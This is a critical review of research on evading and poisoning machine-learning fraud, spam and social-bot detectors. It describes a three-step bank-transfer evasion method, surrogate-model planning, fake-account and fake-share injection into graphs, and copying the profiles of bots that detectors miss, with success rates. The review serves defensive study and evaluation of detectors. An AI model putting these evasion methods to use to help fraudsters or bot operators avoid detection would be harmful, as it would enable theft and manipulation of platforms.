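Attack methods from other fields do not transfer easily to fraud detection. *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) explains that many attacks come from image recognition, where the data have few constraints, and that most target static systems, while a bank has to judge a stream of new payments. A thief also controls only the amount and time of a transfer. The bank computes its features from that transfer and the customer's earlier payments, so an attack that changes the features directly may be impossible to carry out.

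A group in Milan avoided this problem by using real transfers. *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (Carminati, Polino and colleagues, 2018) had already shown, with data from one of Italy's largest banks, that fraudsters could imitate a customer's behaviour. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (Carminati, Santini and colleagues, 2020) then tested attacks on six detectors, including Banksealer, which a bank was using at the time. The 2020 study used two sets of about half a million real transfers each, from 2012–13 and 2014–15. Experts had removed any fraud from the data, so the researchers added artificial fraud to train the detectors.

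Their attacker infects the victim's device or obtains the login details by phishing, and then sees a month of past payments. The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker picks an amount and a list of possible times. These fall just after one of the victim's own payments, or just after that payment has dropped out of a window of an hour, a day, a week or a month.
2. The attacker computes the features that each possible transfer would produce and scores them with a surrogate.
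3. The attacker sends only the transfers that the surrogate classifies as legitimate.

In the black-box tests, the surrogate was a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) trained on the older dataset and with different features from the target's. The detectors flagged the most suspicious 1% of transfers, which is about as many as the bank could inspect. The table shows the share of victims for whom the detector caught at least one fraudulent transfer, under three plans for each victim:

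| Detector | 20 transfers of €2,500 | 10 transfers of €10,000 | 5 transfers of €15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 93% | 84% | 68% |
| Random forest combined with anomaly detection | 100% | 83% | 36% |
| XGBoost | 69% | 49% | 26% |
| Neural network | 44% | 27% | 22% |
| Banksealer | 6% | 20% | 26% |
| Logistic regression | 0% | 1% | 5% |

Against the four best detectors, the thief was safer sending fewer, larger transfers. Under the first plan, about 63% of individual transfers passed the random forest, but each one was another chance to be caught, and the detector caught at least one transfer for 93% of victims. Banksealer and logistic regression missed most of the small transfers and did slightly better with large ones.

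Against the random forest, the thieves still stole about €0.65 million, €2.7 million and €8.1 million under the three plans. The paper describes the plans as equal in total value, but their targets were €4 million, €16 million and €24 million, which explains part of the difference. The paper's formula also counts every transfer that got past the detector, even if the bank had already caught another from the same account, so a bank that froze accounts after the first alarm would lose less.

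Attackers who knew the detector's features, or who had its training data, did about as well as those who knew neither. A white-box attacker, who could test every transfer on an exact copy of the detector, was never caught. The loss this attacker caused still depended on the detector. Under the third plan, it was €7.7 million with the random forest and €23.2 million with logistic regression.

The only defence Carminati and colleagues tested was the choice of detector. They report in their abstract that 60% to 100% of transfers evaded detection, but their detailed results go as low as 45%. They consider the attack risky for an attacker in practice because the dataset of bank transfers it requires is hard to get and a good detector would probably catch them.

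### Fraud that becomes training data

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues (2023) used data from an Italian bank to study the poisoning of regularly retrained fraud detectors. When the detector accepts a fraudulent transfer, the bank records it as legitimate and trains the next model on it. The attacker then tries larger or more frequent transfers, again testing them on a surrogate model first. The bank protects a victim's account as soon as it detects one fraud.

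Each simulated attack targeted 30 victims over two months, while the bank retrained its detector every week or every two weeks. Attackers without full knowledge of the detector stole between about €42,000 and €388,000. The bank eventually detected the fraud against 53% to 91% of victims, but often only after several transfers had gone through. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector (a white-box attacker) was never detected and stole up to €1.03 million.

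It is unclear how much of this was due to poisoning. The amounts grew partly because the attacker planned to increase them. Accepted frauds also raised the victim's usual spending, which made the next large transfer look more normal to any detector that uses averages. Testing a detector that was never retrained would have separated these effects from poisoning, but the experiments did not include one. Retraining weekly instead of every two weeks made little difference in most tests, although a white-box attacker stole almost twice as much from a neural network when the bank retrained it weekly.

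Paladini and colleagues also designed a defence based on what the thief cannot imitate. A thief can copy a customer's usual amounts and times but has to send the money to a different account, often from a different device. The bank therefore takes real transfers, keeps the amount and time, and changes details such as the recipient, internet address and session. It labels the results as fraud and tests them on its current model, then trains a new model that includes the ones the current model missed. The table gives the money stolen by the greediest attacker:

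| Detector | Black-box, no defence | Black-box, with defence | White-box, no defence | White-box, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | €65,107 | €4,330 | €347,093 | €126,509 |
| Random forest combined with anomaly detection | €62,549 | €54,517 | €279,612 | €210,141 |
| XGBoost | €264,530 | €0 | €468,046 | €146,059 |
| Neural network | €273,443 | €151,071 | €488,120 | €374,888 |
| Logistic regression | €238,913 | €36,243 | €871,092 | €360,892 |
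| Support vector machine | €349,876 | €30,637 | €1,029,231 | €161,967 |

The defence worked mainly by catching the first attempt. Once a fraud had passed, the model often continued to accept larger ones. The defence helped the combined detector least, and in one black-box test with a more cautious attacker, that detector's losses rose by 32%.

The defence also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the detector. This is a substantial drawback, because the detectors already flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers without it, and the bank in the 2020 study could inspect only about 1% of all transfers.

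Two standard defences, removing unusual transactions from the training data and a form of adversarial training borrowed from image recognition, did not help consistently. Removing unusual transactions failed because the fraudulent transfers were designed to resemble the victim's own. Fursov and colleagues spotted appended payments easily, but their network had learned from examples of the attack, while the anomaly detectors had only ordinary behaviour for comparison. The defence that worked in Milan also trained the detector on imitations of the attack. Additions may therefore be much easier to recognise with a detector trained on examples of the attack than with one that only looks for departures from normal behaviour.

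### Learning from accepted and rejected card payments

Someone who steals a card number usually cannot see the owner's past payments. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) therefore assumes an attacker who has neither that history nor any training data. The attacker knows in general how card fraud detectors work but learns about the target detector only by attempting payments and seeing which ones it accepts.

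The method uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its choices through rewards. It divides a payment's features into three groups: those the attacker can choose, such as the amount; those the attacker knows but cannot change; and those the attacker cannot see, such as summaries of past activity on the card. The program proposes values for the features it controls, receives a reward of 1 if the detector accepts the payment and 0 if not, and adjusts its next proposal. Each attempt is a real fraud attempt, so a program that learns slowly wastes stolen cards.

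Lunghi and colleagues tested this on simulated card payments, where they could separate features of the payment itself from summaries of the customer's and the payment terminal's past activity. The table shows the average share of fraudulent payments accepted over the first 300 and the first 4,000 attempts:

| Features hidden from the attacker and outside their control | Random forest, 300 | Random forest, 4,000 | Neural network, 300 | Neural network, 4,000 |
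|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 75% | 72% | 89% |
| Terminal history | 12% | 53% | 64% | 91% |
| Customer history | 32% | 74% | 79% | 92% |
| Both | 24% | 28% | 80% | 97% |

The last row is closest to the position of a thief with a stolen card. In that case, the attack achieved little against the random forest, which already missed 18% of ordinary fraud. The neural network missed a similar share of ordinary fraud, 19%, but accepted 97% of the attacker's payments.

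Lunghi and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, which learned the statistics of genuine payments from a sample and copied them. When it had access to neither history, it succeeded 26% of the time against the random forest and 33% against the neural network. Trial and error was much more effective against the neural network.

They also used a dataset of real European card payments from 2013. Its publishers had mixed the features together to protect privacy, so the researchers chose at random which of the resulting mixtures the attacker controlled. When the attacker controlled only a quarter of them, the attack succeeded 64% to 69% of the time against the random forest and 96% against the neural network. These rates may be too high, because a real thief cannot set one mixture independently of the others.

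The simulation also omits a disadvantage the thief would face from being unable to erase records. Each attempt starts afresh, so thousands of attempted frauds leave no trace in the card and terminal histories. At a real bank, the attempts would accumulate in those histories, and some would lead to blocked cards or customer complaints. The thief would also need enough cards to keep learning. Lunghi and colleagues say the attack is not ready for use against real systems.

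The researchers do not report amounts stolen and did not test a defence, but they are studying whether a detector can learn mainly from features that the attacker can neither see nor control.

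## Experiments that add fake accounts to a graph

In theory, adding accounts can do as much harm as editing existing links, but much of the evidence comes from networks of scientific papers. Several groups have run the same kind of attack on graphs of reviews, news, insurance claims and social-media accounts, and measured how much fraud the detectors then missed.

### How MonTi hides a gang

Choi and colleagues designed MonTi, an attack that hides all of a gang's existing fraud nodes, $\mathcal{T}$, at once. It chooses up to $\Delta$ new nodes and $\eta$ new links so that the detector catches as few of the fraud nodes as possible:

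$$\min_{G'} \sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_t(G') = \text{fraud}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |\mathcal{V}_{in}| \le \Delta,\; |\mathcal{E}_{in}| \le \eta.$$

Here $\hat y_t(G')$ is the detector's decision on node $t$ in the changed graph. The attack is a black-box evasion attack, so MonTi plans against a surrogate. It works in four steps:

1. **Choose candidate neighbours.** MonTi considers the nodes within two links of the gang and keeps at most 128 of them. A learned score ranks them by their features, their number of links, the number of gang members they touch and the surrogate's internal state for them.
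2. **Encode everything together.** The gang's nodes, the candidates and the new nodes, which start as random numbers, go into a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. It updates each node's state using the states of all the others, so the plan for one new node can take account of the rest.
3. **Generate features and links at once.** The final state of each new node determines its features, and the similarity between two states gives a score for the link between them. Every new node gets one link to a gang member. The remaining links go to the highest-scoring pairs, so some new nodes can have many more links than others.
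4. **Train against the surrogate.** MonTi adjusts its own parameters to reduce the loss

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \max\big(s_t^{\text{fraud}} - s_t^{\text{legit}},\, 0\big),$$

where the two terms are the surrogate's scores for "fraud" and "legitimate". A fraud node adds nothing to the loss once its legitimate score is the higher one, so training concentrates on the nodes that the surrogate still catches.

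MonTi can plan attacks for gangs that were not in its training data. The earlier methods in the comparison mostly add nodes one at a time, choose features and links in separate steps, and fix the number of links per node in advance.

### News, reviews and insurance claims

The nodes in these experiments are not accounts but the things that fraudsters produce:

| | GossipCop-S | YelpChi | LifeIns |
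|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 16,488 news articles | 45,900 reviews | 122,792 medical insurance claims |
| Fraud nodes | 3,898 | 6,656 | 1,264 |
| What links two nodes | Several users tweeted both | Same author, or same product and the same month or star rating | Rules written by insurance experts |
| What counts as a gang | Fake articles tweeted by one user | Fake reviews by one user, or of one product in one month | Fraudulent claims grouped with the experts' guidance |
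| Average size of a test gang | 11.6 | 4.9 | 5.5 |
| Average budget | 52 nodes, 2,356 links | 25 nodes, 2,120 links | 19 nodes, 130 links |

The experiments let gangs add a lot of data relative to their size. On YelpChi, an average gang adds 25 reviews, each with more than 80 links, to hide about five existing reviews. Choi and colleagues set the number of new nodes at 5% of the gang and its neighbours combined (20% on LifeIns), with a cap based on the average gang.

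A fraudster may also be unable to create these links. A Yelp reviewer chooses a product, a rating and a date, and the new review is then linked to every review that matches. MonTi picks 80 links individually, which a reviewer cannot do. On GossipCop-S, users who tweeted a new article along with two old ones would also create a link between the old ones, which MonTi's rules do not allow.

Choi and colleagues attacked three ordinary GNNs (GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT) and three designed for fraud. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which neighbours to use, partly by similarity. GAGA sorts neighbours into groups, partly by whether their known label is fraud, legitimate or missing, and aggregates each group separately. The table gives misclassification rates for the fraud detectors when the surrogate was a GCN:

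| Dataset | Detector | No attack | Best earlier method | MonTi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GossipCop-S | CARE-GNN | 48.0% | 60.7% | 88.4% |
| GossipCop-S | PC-GNN | 55.6% | 66.3% | 89.4% |
| GossipCop-S | GAGA | 21.7% | 25.8% | 41.3% |
| YelpChi | CARE-GNN | 29.8% | 34.8% | 55.6% |
| YelpChi | PC-GNN | 59.1% | 63.6% | 94.2% |
| YelpChi | GAGA | 28.0% | 28.8% | 29.6% |
| LifeIns | CARE-GNN | 16.4% | 18.3% | 18.6% |
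| LifeIns | PC-GNN | 16.2% | 20.1% | 19.8% |
| LifeIns | GAGA | 15.7% | 23.4% | 27.3% |

GAGA resisted the attacks best on the news and review graphs. Choi and colleagues attribute this to its grouping, which puts all the injected nodes in the unlabelled group. An attacker can choose a new node's features and links but cannot give it a "legitimate" label, because only the platform assigns labels.

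These detectors were hardest to attack on the insurance dataset, LifeIns. Choi and colleagues point out that its features are discrete, which limits the values the attacker can choose. But discrete features did not protect the ordinary GNNs. When the surrogate was the same type of model as the detector, GCN's misclassification rate on LifeIns rose from 27.7% to 99.5%, and GAT's from 16.8% to 100%.

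Knowing the type of detector did not always help the attacker. On YelpChi, MonTi raised GAGA's rate to 37.7% instead of 29.6% when the surrogate was GAGA itself. But it raised CARE-GNN's rate to only 31.9% with CARE-GNN as the surrogate, compared with 55.6% with a GCN. An attacker who knows the target is CARE-GNN could still use a GCN as the surrogate, so the attack MonTi found using CARE-GNN was not the best available.

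### High error rates before the attack

Before any attack, CARE-GNN missed 48.0% of the gangs' fake articles, while GAT, an ordinary GNN, missed only 11.3%. The attack raised CARE-GNN's miss rate to 88.4%, but a platform would be unlikely to choose a detector that was already so weak at this task. The attack also worked on GAT, whose miss rate rose to 94.3% when the surrogate was also GAT. On YelpChi, the GCN missed 87.1% of the gangs' reviews without an attack, which left little room for MonTi to raise the rate.

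The averages also give extra weight to widely tweeted fake articles, because a fake article belongs to the gang of every user who tweeted it and counts once in each. They weight gangs by size too, so large gangs dominate them.

For all three fraud detectors, the attack changed the misclassification rate outside the targeted gang by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a platform that monitored only its overall error rate would not notice it. Choi and colleagues do not report how often the detectors flagged the injected nodes, though such flags might have exposed the attack.

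### Random additions and the size of the gang

Much of MonTi's success on GossipCop-S did not depend on careful planning. Choi and colleagues replaced parts of the method with random choices and attacked the same detectors:

| Version of the attack | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 48.0% | 55.6% | 21.7% |
| Features copied from random nodes | 78.2% | 77.8% | 25.7% |
| Random links | 79.6% | 81.4% | 39.3% |
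| Full MonTi | 88.8% | 89.9% | 43.7% |

With copied features, the attack still achieved about three-quarters of the full increase against CARE-GNN and two-thirds against PC-GNN, but less than a fifth against GAGA. About 76% of the articles in this graph are genuine, so most of the copies would look legitimate. This resembles diluting a mean with innocent neighbours, and a fraudster could do it without training a transformer. The paper did not test random features and random links together. GossipCop-S also had the largest budgets of the datasets.

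They also divided the GossipCop-S gangs by the combined number of gang members and neighbours:

| Gang and neighbours | CARE-GNN, before and after | PC-GNN, before and after | GAGA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 48.0%, then 58.7% | 54.5%, then 61.6% | 16.4%, then 28.0% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 51.3%, then 83.4% | 58.4%, then 86.4% | 11.6%, then 28.0% |
| Over 1,000 | 55.0%, then 98.7% | 61.4%, then 98.2% | 28.7%, then 56.1% |

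Choi and colleagues conclude that large gangs are a particular threat to GNNs. However, their budget formula gives a gang in the first row exactly one new node, with at most nine links, and a gang in the last row at least 50 new nodes, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of gang size from the effect of budget. They defend the formula by saying that a well-connected gang has more resources, which is a plausible assumption but not a finding. The first row is the most relevant to a lone fraudster, and there one added node raised misclassification by 7 to 12 percentage points.

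In all these graphs, every link has the same type, although the YelpChi links come from three different relations. GAGA was designed to use such differences. A detector that kept the relations separate could give more weight to a shared author than to a shared month, and an outsider cannot post a review under someone else's name. MonTi has not been tested against such a detector, which Choi and colleagues leave to future work. They also suggest defences, including adversarial training and methods that look for groups within a node's neighbourhood, but did not test them.

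### One helper for a social bot

The smallest attack of this type adds one account and one link. *My Brother Helps Me* tested it on two collections of Twitter accounts, Cresci-2015 and TwiBot-22. The method uses G-NIA, one of the earlier attacks compared with MonTi, to generate a numerical representation of the added account, then converts it into profile values that a person could enter.

The researchers restricted the profile to keep the attack cheap. The helper has no followers, so the attacker doesn't have to buy any. It has been active for at most 100 days and has no profile description or tweets. It may claim to follow up to 5,000 accounts, which fits poorly with its single link in the graph.

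On Cresci-2015, about 95% of target bots passed as human, and the four detectors almost never flagged the helper. TwiBot-22 was harder. The table compares the full method with two simpler versions, one that picks the link at random and one in which the helper is a copy of the target bot:

| Detector | Target passes: full | Target passes: random link | Target passes: copy | Helper flagged: full | Helper flagged: random link | Helper flagged: copy |
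|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 94.0% | 93.8% | 86.0% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 39.2% |
| HGT | 89.4% | 86.5% | 84.4% | 5.4% | 4.3% | 26.9% |
| Simple-HGN | 74.9% | 75.5% | 74.1% | 7.4% | 6.4% | 37.5% |
| R-GCN | 73.7% | 74.4% | 74.9% | 12.9% | 8.4% | 35.3% |

A random link worked about as well as a planned one. Adding a copy of the target bot hid the bot from the last two detectors as well as adding a carefully designed helper did, possibly because these detectors already missed most of the target bots. The paper doesn't report miss rates before the attack, so the success rates may greatly overstate the helper's effect.

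The design mattered more for the helper's own safety, as detectors flagged the copies far more often than the designed helpers. The choice of surrogate had an even larger effect. When the surrogate was a GCN, which does not distinguish following from being followed, the detectors flagged between 67% and 80% of the helpers on TwiBot-22, although the target bots still passed at least 74% of the time. An attacker with a poor surrogate might therefore protect the target bot but expose the helper.

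### Fake shares instead of fake links

These attacks add links directly to the detector's graph, but in practice the platform decides how to turn new records into links. Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2024) account for this in *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors*. (They are a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied heterophily.) Their attack, GAFSI, adds posts in which accounts the attacker controls share a news item, then lets each detector build its usual graph.

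GAFSI first uses surrogate models to select the accounts whose posting histories should most influence the decision. Each account then shares either the news item or an existing post about it. Finally, the attack copies text from existing posts into the new ones, again choosing the text that should mislead the surrogates most.

The researchers tested detectors built on four kinds of graph, using news from the fact-checking sites Politifact and Gossipcop. The table shows the share of fake news that one detector of each kind classified as real:

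| Graph | Detector | Politifact: no attack | Politifact: random | Politifact: GAFSI | Gossipcop: no attack | Gossipcop: random | Gossipcop: GAFSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users linked to the news they share | GCN | 20% | 16% | 100% | 2% | 1% | 57% |
| News items linked by common users | DECOR-GCN | 18% | 31% | 92% | 7% | 6% | 78% |
| Tree of shares | UPFD-GCN | 26% | 29% | 98% | 2% | 2% | 85% |
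| Tree of shares, read in both directions | BiGCN | 21% | 22% | 91% | 4% | 5% | 63% |

These detectors missed little fake news on Gossipcop before the attack, so the increases there are stronger evidence than those for CARE-GNN. Detectors with attention were often harder to fool. On Gossipcop, for example, GAFSI raised GAT's error rate on the first graph from 4% to only 23%.

Unlike MonTi's copied features, random sharing had almost no effect on Gossipcop. The random attack used empty posts, which may account for part of the difference. In a separate test of detectors that use the text of the posts, UPFD-GCN misclassified 10% of Politifact news without an attack, 13% after empty posts were added, 19% after posts with randomly copied text and 95% after posts with text chosen by GAFSI. GAFSI's advantage over randomly copied text was smaller against some other detectors.

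Zhu, Pan and colleagues again set a generous budget, allowing as many fake shares as the item had original sharers, which doubles its record of sharing. A story with 500 sharers would take 500 controlled accounts, each with a suitable posting history. The attack worked less well on items with more original sharers, and with smaller budgets. The researchers did not test any defences.

The same method also made real news look fake. On Politifact, it raised the share of real news that the GCN misclassified from 4% to 95%. Additions can therefore harm honest publishers, who cannot delete other people's posts, as well as protect dishonest ones.

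### Links from two hundred controlled bots

*RoBCTRL* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) limits the attacker to accounts that a bot operator might plausibly control. The attacker has 100 simple automated bots, 50 "cyborg" bots with fuller profiles and more social connections, and 50 new bots, and can add links only from these 200 accounts. A diffusion model generates the new bots by adding noise to a real user's features and then removing it, which leaves a slightly altered copy.

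A separate learning program controls each type of bot. It links one of its bots to a target account, receives a reward of 1 if a surrogate GCN then misclassifies the target and −1 if not, and adjusts its next choice. The attacker does not know the real detector but can see every account's posts, profile and friendships, and some of the labels.

The table shows accuracy before and after the attack for three of the six detectors. The numbers of links follow from the budgets stated in the paper:

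| Dataset | Links added | GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-15 | About 2,100 | 91.8%, then 63.2% | 92.0%, then 48.2% | 95.1%, then 56.6% |
| TwiBot-20 | About 9,100 | 79.1%, then 71.9% | 85.5%, then 54.1% | 85.4%, then 84.0% |
| MGTAB-Large | About 9,300 | 83.3%, then 70.8% | 83.4%, then 72.2% | 86.5%, then 84.6% |
| MGTAB | About 6,000 | 78.5%, then 76.1% | 73.0%, then 72.2% | 85.7%, then 83.4% |

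GraphSAGE's performance fell only slightly on the two large graphs. Yang and colleagues explain that it uses only a sample of each account's neighbours, so it ignores many of the added links. Sampling did not help on Cresci-15, where accounts have few links and the attack increased the total number of links by 15%.

The researchers attribute MGTAB's resistance to the density of its graph, which has 1.7 million links. Part of the resistance has a simpler explanation. About 73% of the labelled accounts are human, and GAT was no more accurate before the attack than a detector that called every account human, so its accuracy had little room to fall. Accuracy is also a poor measure of evasion because it falls when the detector mistakes humans for bots. On Cresci-15, where 63% of accounts are bots, a detector that called every account a bot would catch all of them but have an accuracy of only 63%.

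The simple automated accounts caused most of the drop in accuracy. GAT's accuracy on TwiBot-20 fell to 59.5% when the attacker used only these accounts, and to 54.1% when the attacker used all three types.

The attack did much more damage than five others that could change links outside the attacker's own accounts. On Cresci-15, none of the five lowered GAT's accuracy below 87%. If we set aside the effect of adding 50 new bots, the best possible attack with that wider access would be at least as strong, so the gap mainly shows that the other five methods were poorly optimised.

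These results varied widely between runs, and the main experiment used only one random seed. When Yang and colleagues tested a faster version of their method, they reran the original with 1,000 training steps for comparison. In that rerun, the attack reduced AirGNN's accuracy on Cresci-15 to 76.8%, compared with 45.2% in the main experiment. On MGTAB, it reduced the accuracy of another detector, APPNP, to 52.2%, compared with 77.1% in the main experiment. Yang and colleagues tested no defences, though they recommend looking for groups of accounts that act together.

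### Measuring promotion instead of errors

Misclassification rates treat every missed fake as equally harmful, but a spammer's customer pays for sales. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, measure a campaign by the revenue it brings the business. They take their estimate from earlier marketing research on Yelp, in which reviews by "elite" members, whom the site recognises for frequent, high-quality reviews, have extra influence. The gain for a product is

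$$PE = 0.035\,\Delta(\text{average rating}) + 0.036\,\Delta(\text{average elite rating}),$$

where the changes come from the fake reviews that remain after the detector has removed its most suspicious 1%. The baseline revenue is 1.

Suppose a restaurant has 50 reviews, ten of them by elite members, and both averages are three stars. Two fake five-star reviews from new accounts raise the overall average to 3.08, a gain of about 0.003. If they come from elite accounts instead, they also raise the elite average to 3.33, and the gain is about 0.015, more than five times as much for the same number of undetected fakes.

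The spammer can only add reviews. Dou and colleagues justify this on practical grounds, because deleting reviews can look suspicious and undoes the effect of earlier attacks. They simulated five strategies against five detectors, including FRAUDAR, the method that searches for dense blocks. The table gives the practical effect on YelpChi:

| Strategy | Against FRAUDAR | Against the other four detectors |
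|---|---|---|
| Elite accounts chosen at random | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite accounts chosen to avoid dense blocks | 4.90 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite accounts chosen to avoid suspicious behaviour | 3.07 | 4.90–4.91 |
| Elite accounts chosen to avoid suspicious connections | 1.42 | 4.89–4.91 |
| New accounts, one review each | 0.58 | 0.53–0.59 |

A spammer can evade FRAUDAR by using each new account only once, but this achieved only about an eighth as much promotion as the best strategies. The spammer is therefore limited less by being able only to add data than by the supply of established accounts, which take time to build or money to buy. FRAUDAR was the only detector that greatly reduced the effect of any strategy using elite accounts, and it failed when the spammer spread reviews across those accounts at random.

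For four of the five detectors, the practical effect of promotion fell only slightly as recall, the share of fakes caught, rose from 0 to 80%. Such a detector can remove many obvious fakes from new accounts but miss the few reviews from elite accounts that do most of the harm.

Dou and colleagues then let both sides adapt. Their method, Nash-Detect, gives the detectors weights $q$ and the spamming strategies weights $p$, and looks for a solution to

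$$\min_q \max_p \sum_{v} \max\{0,\, PE(v; p, q)\},$$

where the sum covers the promoted products. In each of 50 rounds, the simulated spammer posts reviews and the combined detector removes the most suspicious ones. The spammer then gives more weight to the strategies that earned the most. The detector adjusts its weights to catch the missed reviews, with more emphasis on those that caused more promotion.

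In training, the combination of detectors had a better worst case than any single detector. The researchers then tested it on new sets of spammer accounts that promoted the same products. The combination allowed the least promotion on two of three Yelp datasets, but FRAUDAR did better on the third, YelpZip. More of the test accounts in YelpZip had written over 100 reviews, and they formed large dense blocks that FRAUDAR could easily find.

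Nash-Detect is the only defence in these studies that researchers trained against an adapting attacker. Its simulated spammer could only mix the five given strategies, but a real spammer could invent a new one. The method also assumes that staff check every flagged review and never delete a genuine one, so false alarms do no harm in its model.

### How far the rankings of attacks can be trusted

Each of these studies used its own targets, detectors and budgets. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran more than 453,000 experiments with seven attacks on six graphs to examine how much such choices matter. Their attacks edit links or features rather than inject nodes, and none of their graphs contains fraud, so their results are more relevant to the methods of the studies above than to the figures they report.

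The ranking of attacks depended heavily on the graph. Nettack, a well-known method, had an average rank of 1.6 out of seven on homophilous graphs without defences and 5.5 on heterophilous ones. The researchers also tested a deliberately naive attack that picks links using only the nodes' degrees and features. It came last on homophilous graphs, but when the models had defences, it was the strongest attack in 19 of 45 evasion tests on those graphs.

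Carefully tuning the attacked model also changed the misclassification rate, by an average of 15 percentage points for one combination of attack and GNN. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on two of the graphs, but sometimes harder on a third. Choi and colleagues searched for good settings for the ordinary GNNs but ran the fraud detectors with the settings from their original papers, so part of the difference between CARE-GNN and GAGA may come from those settings.

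Another problem is that experiments usually choose targets without considering how many links they have. Well-connected accounts are hard to hide with a few additions. Ngo and colleagues attacked only nodes that the model had classified correctly, and allowed between one and five changes per target. Even without a defence, the attacks succeeded against only 5% to 28% of the nodes with the most links. MonTi almost always succeeded for gangs with over 1,000 neighbours, but those gangs could add at least 50 nodes, so its results do not show that a few additions are enough.

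Low error rates can also be misleading. GNNGuard, the pruning model, had a misclassification rate of zero on the heterophilous graph Chameleon because it had removed every link. This protected it from attacks that use links, but also kept it from learning anything from them.

Ngo and colleagues also warn that researchers often test new attacks under better conditions than the older ones in the comparison. The older attacks compared with MonTi had at least one such disadvantage. G²A2C was built for single targets and Cluster Attack normally queries the detector, so Choi and colleagues had to adapt both. Against a GCN on GossipCop-S, Cluster Attack and the earlier TDGIA even helped the detector, reducing its misclassification rate from 46.7% to about 43%. Outperforming such methods is weak evidence that MonTi is close to the best possible attack. MonTi's increases in misclassification over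 the unattacked rates do not depend on this comparison, and they show that added nodes alone can hide fraud from these detectors when the budget is large.

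## Experiments that switch restrictions on and off

Each attack in the last section followed its own rules, so the results don't show how much any one rule matters. A better test is to run the same attacks on the same detector with and without a restriction, as in the experiments that appended or replaced payments in bank clients' histories.

Yang and colleagues tested their new attack only under the tighter rules and the older attacks only under the looser ones. Mukherjee and colleagues, who presented BoCloak at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2026, ran the older attacks and their own under both sets of rules.

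### Bots without human follow-backs

A Twitter bot can follow anyone, but its owner cannot make a person follow it back. In the unrestricted tests, an attack could add or remove any of the target bot's links, including follows from humans. In the restricted tests, it could not add follows from humans, and new links had to be plausible given the accounts' ages.

The forbidden links appear to be the most useful for evading detection. In Mukherjee and colleagues' counts, the detector BotRGCN missed about 71% of bots with at least one human follower, compared with 51% of those with at least one bot follower. Bots that attract human followers may also differ in other ways, so the followers may not be the cause.

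BotRGCN is a GNN that treats different kinds of relation separately. The largest dataset was TwiBot-22, with one million Twitter accounts, of which 14% are bots. For each test, the researchers picked 50 bots that the detector had caught and restored the original graph before attacking the next bot. With one edit per bot and no restrictions, Nettack made BotRGCN classify 79.8% of them as human. Under the restrictions, Nettack's success rate fell to 9.3%, and the success rates of three other established attacks fell from 72–84% to 4–9%. Even with five edits per bot, the best of the four attacks hid only 24.7%.

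BoCloak hid 86.7% with one edit under the same restrictions.

### Copying bots that the detector misses

BoCloak looks for bots that the detector already classifies as human and gives the target similar neighbours. It describes an account by its direct neighbours, representing each as a row of numbers that covers the neighbour's age, number of links, profile and posts, whether it is a bot, and which of the two accounts follows the other. It gives more weight to older and better-connected neighbours.

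To compare two neighbourhoods, BoCloak uses optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. Apart from a smoothing term that speeds up the calculation, the distance between accounts $v$ and $w$ is

$$D(v,w) = \min_{P \ge 0} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j P_{ij} = a_i,\;\; \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j.$$

Here $a_i$ is the weight of neighbour $i$ of $v$, and $b_j$ is the weight of neighbour $j$ of $w$. $C_{ij}$ measures how different the two neighbours are, and $P_{ij}$ is how much weight moves from one to the other.

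Suppose that age is the only feature and that every account has two followers of equal weight. Bot A's followers are 1 and 2 years old, bot B's are 5 and 8, and a human's are 6 and 8. Turning A's followers into the human's costs (5 + 6)/2 = 5.5, but turning B's into the human's costs only (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The distance between the two bots is (4 + 6)/2 = 5. BoCloak then computes a margin for each bot,

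$$m(v) = D(v, \text{nearest human}) - D(v, \text{nearest other bot}),$$

which is 0.5 for A and −4.5 for B. A low margin means that a bot's surroundings resemble a human's, so B would be a good account to copy.

The real BoCloak method learns the costs $C_{ij}$ from labelled accounts, so that accounts of the same type end up close together and bots end up far from humans. As templates, it keeps low-margin bots that the detector misses. It then copies a template's profile to the target, except for features that depend on age, and the template's most important links, except for follows from humans. It normally uses each template no more than three times, because a platform that discovers one bot could use its pattern of links to find the copies.

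BoCloak succeeded more often when its edits were constrained to be plausible. In tests with five edits on TwiBot-22, removing the penalty for matching neighbours with very different ages or numbers of links cut its success rate from 94.0% to 55.2%.

### What the failure of older attacks implies

The four older attacks failed under the restrictions, but BoCloak succeeded under the same rules, so a platform that tested only the older attacks could wrongly conclude that its detector is safe. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the older attacks' failure to the smaller set of permitted edits. Those attacks were also badly suited to the test. Their edits were planned against a GCN, which ignores the direction of links, and PR-BCD ran with a setting for undirected graphs, although the main restriction concerns link direction.

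A fairer way to measure the effect of restrictions is to compare the best attack's success with and without them. With one edit on TwiBot-22, BoCloak was the best attack in both cases, hiding 86.7% of bots. The reported spread was also identical, perhaps because BoCloak never uses the forbidden links and the researchers reported one set of runs twice. With five edits, GOttack did best without restrictions, hiding 99.6% of bots, and BoCloak did best with them, hiding 94.0%. In samples of 50 bots, chance could explain this difference.

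The small samples matter less for the main comparison, between BoCloak and Nettack, because the gap is far larger than the margin of error. That margin is about nine percentage points for a rate of 87% with 50 bots.

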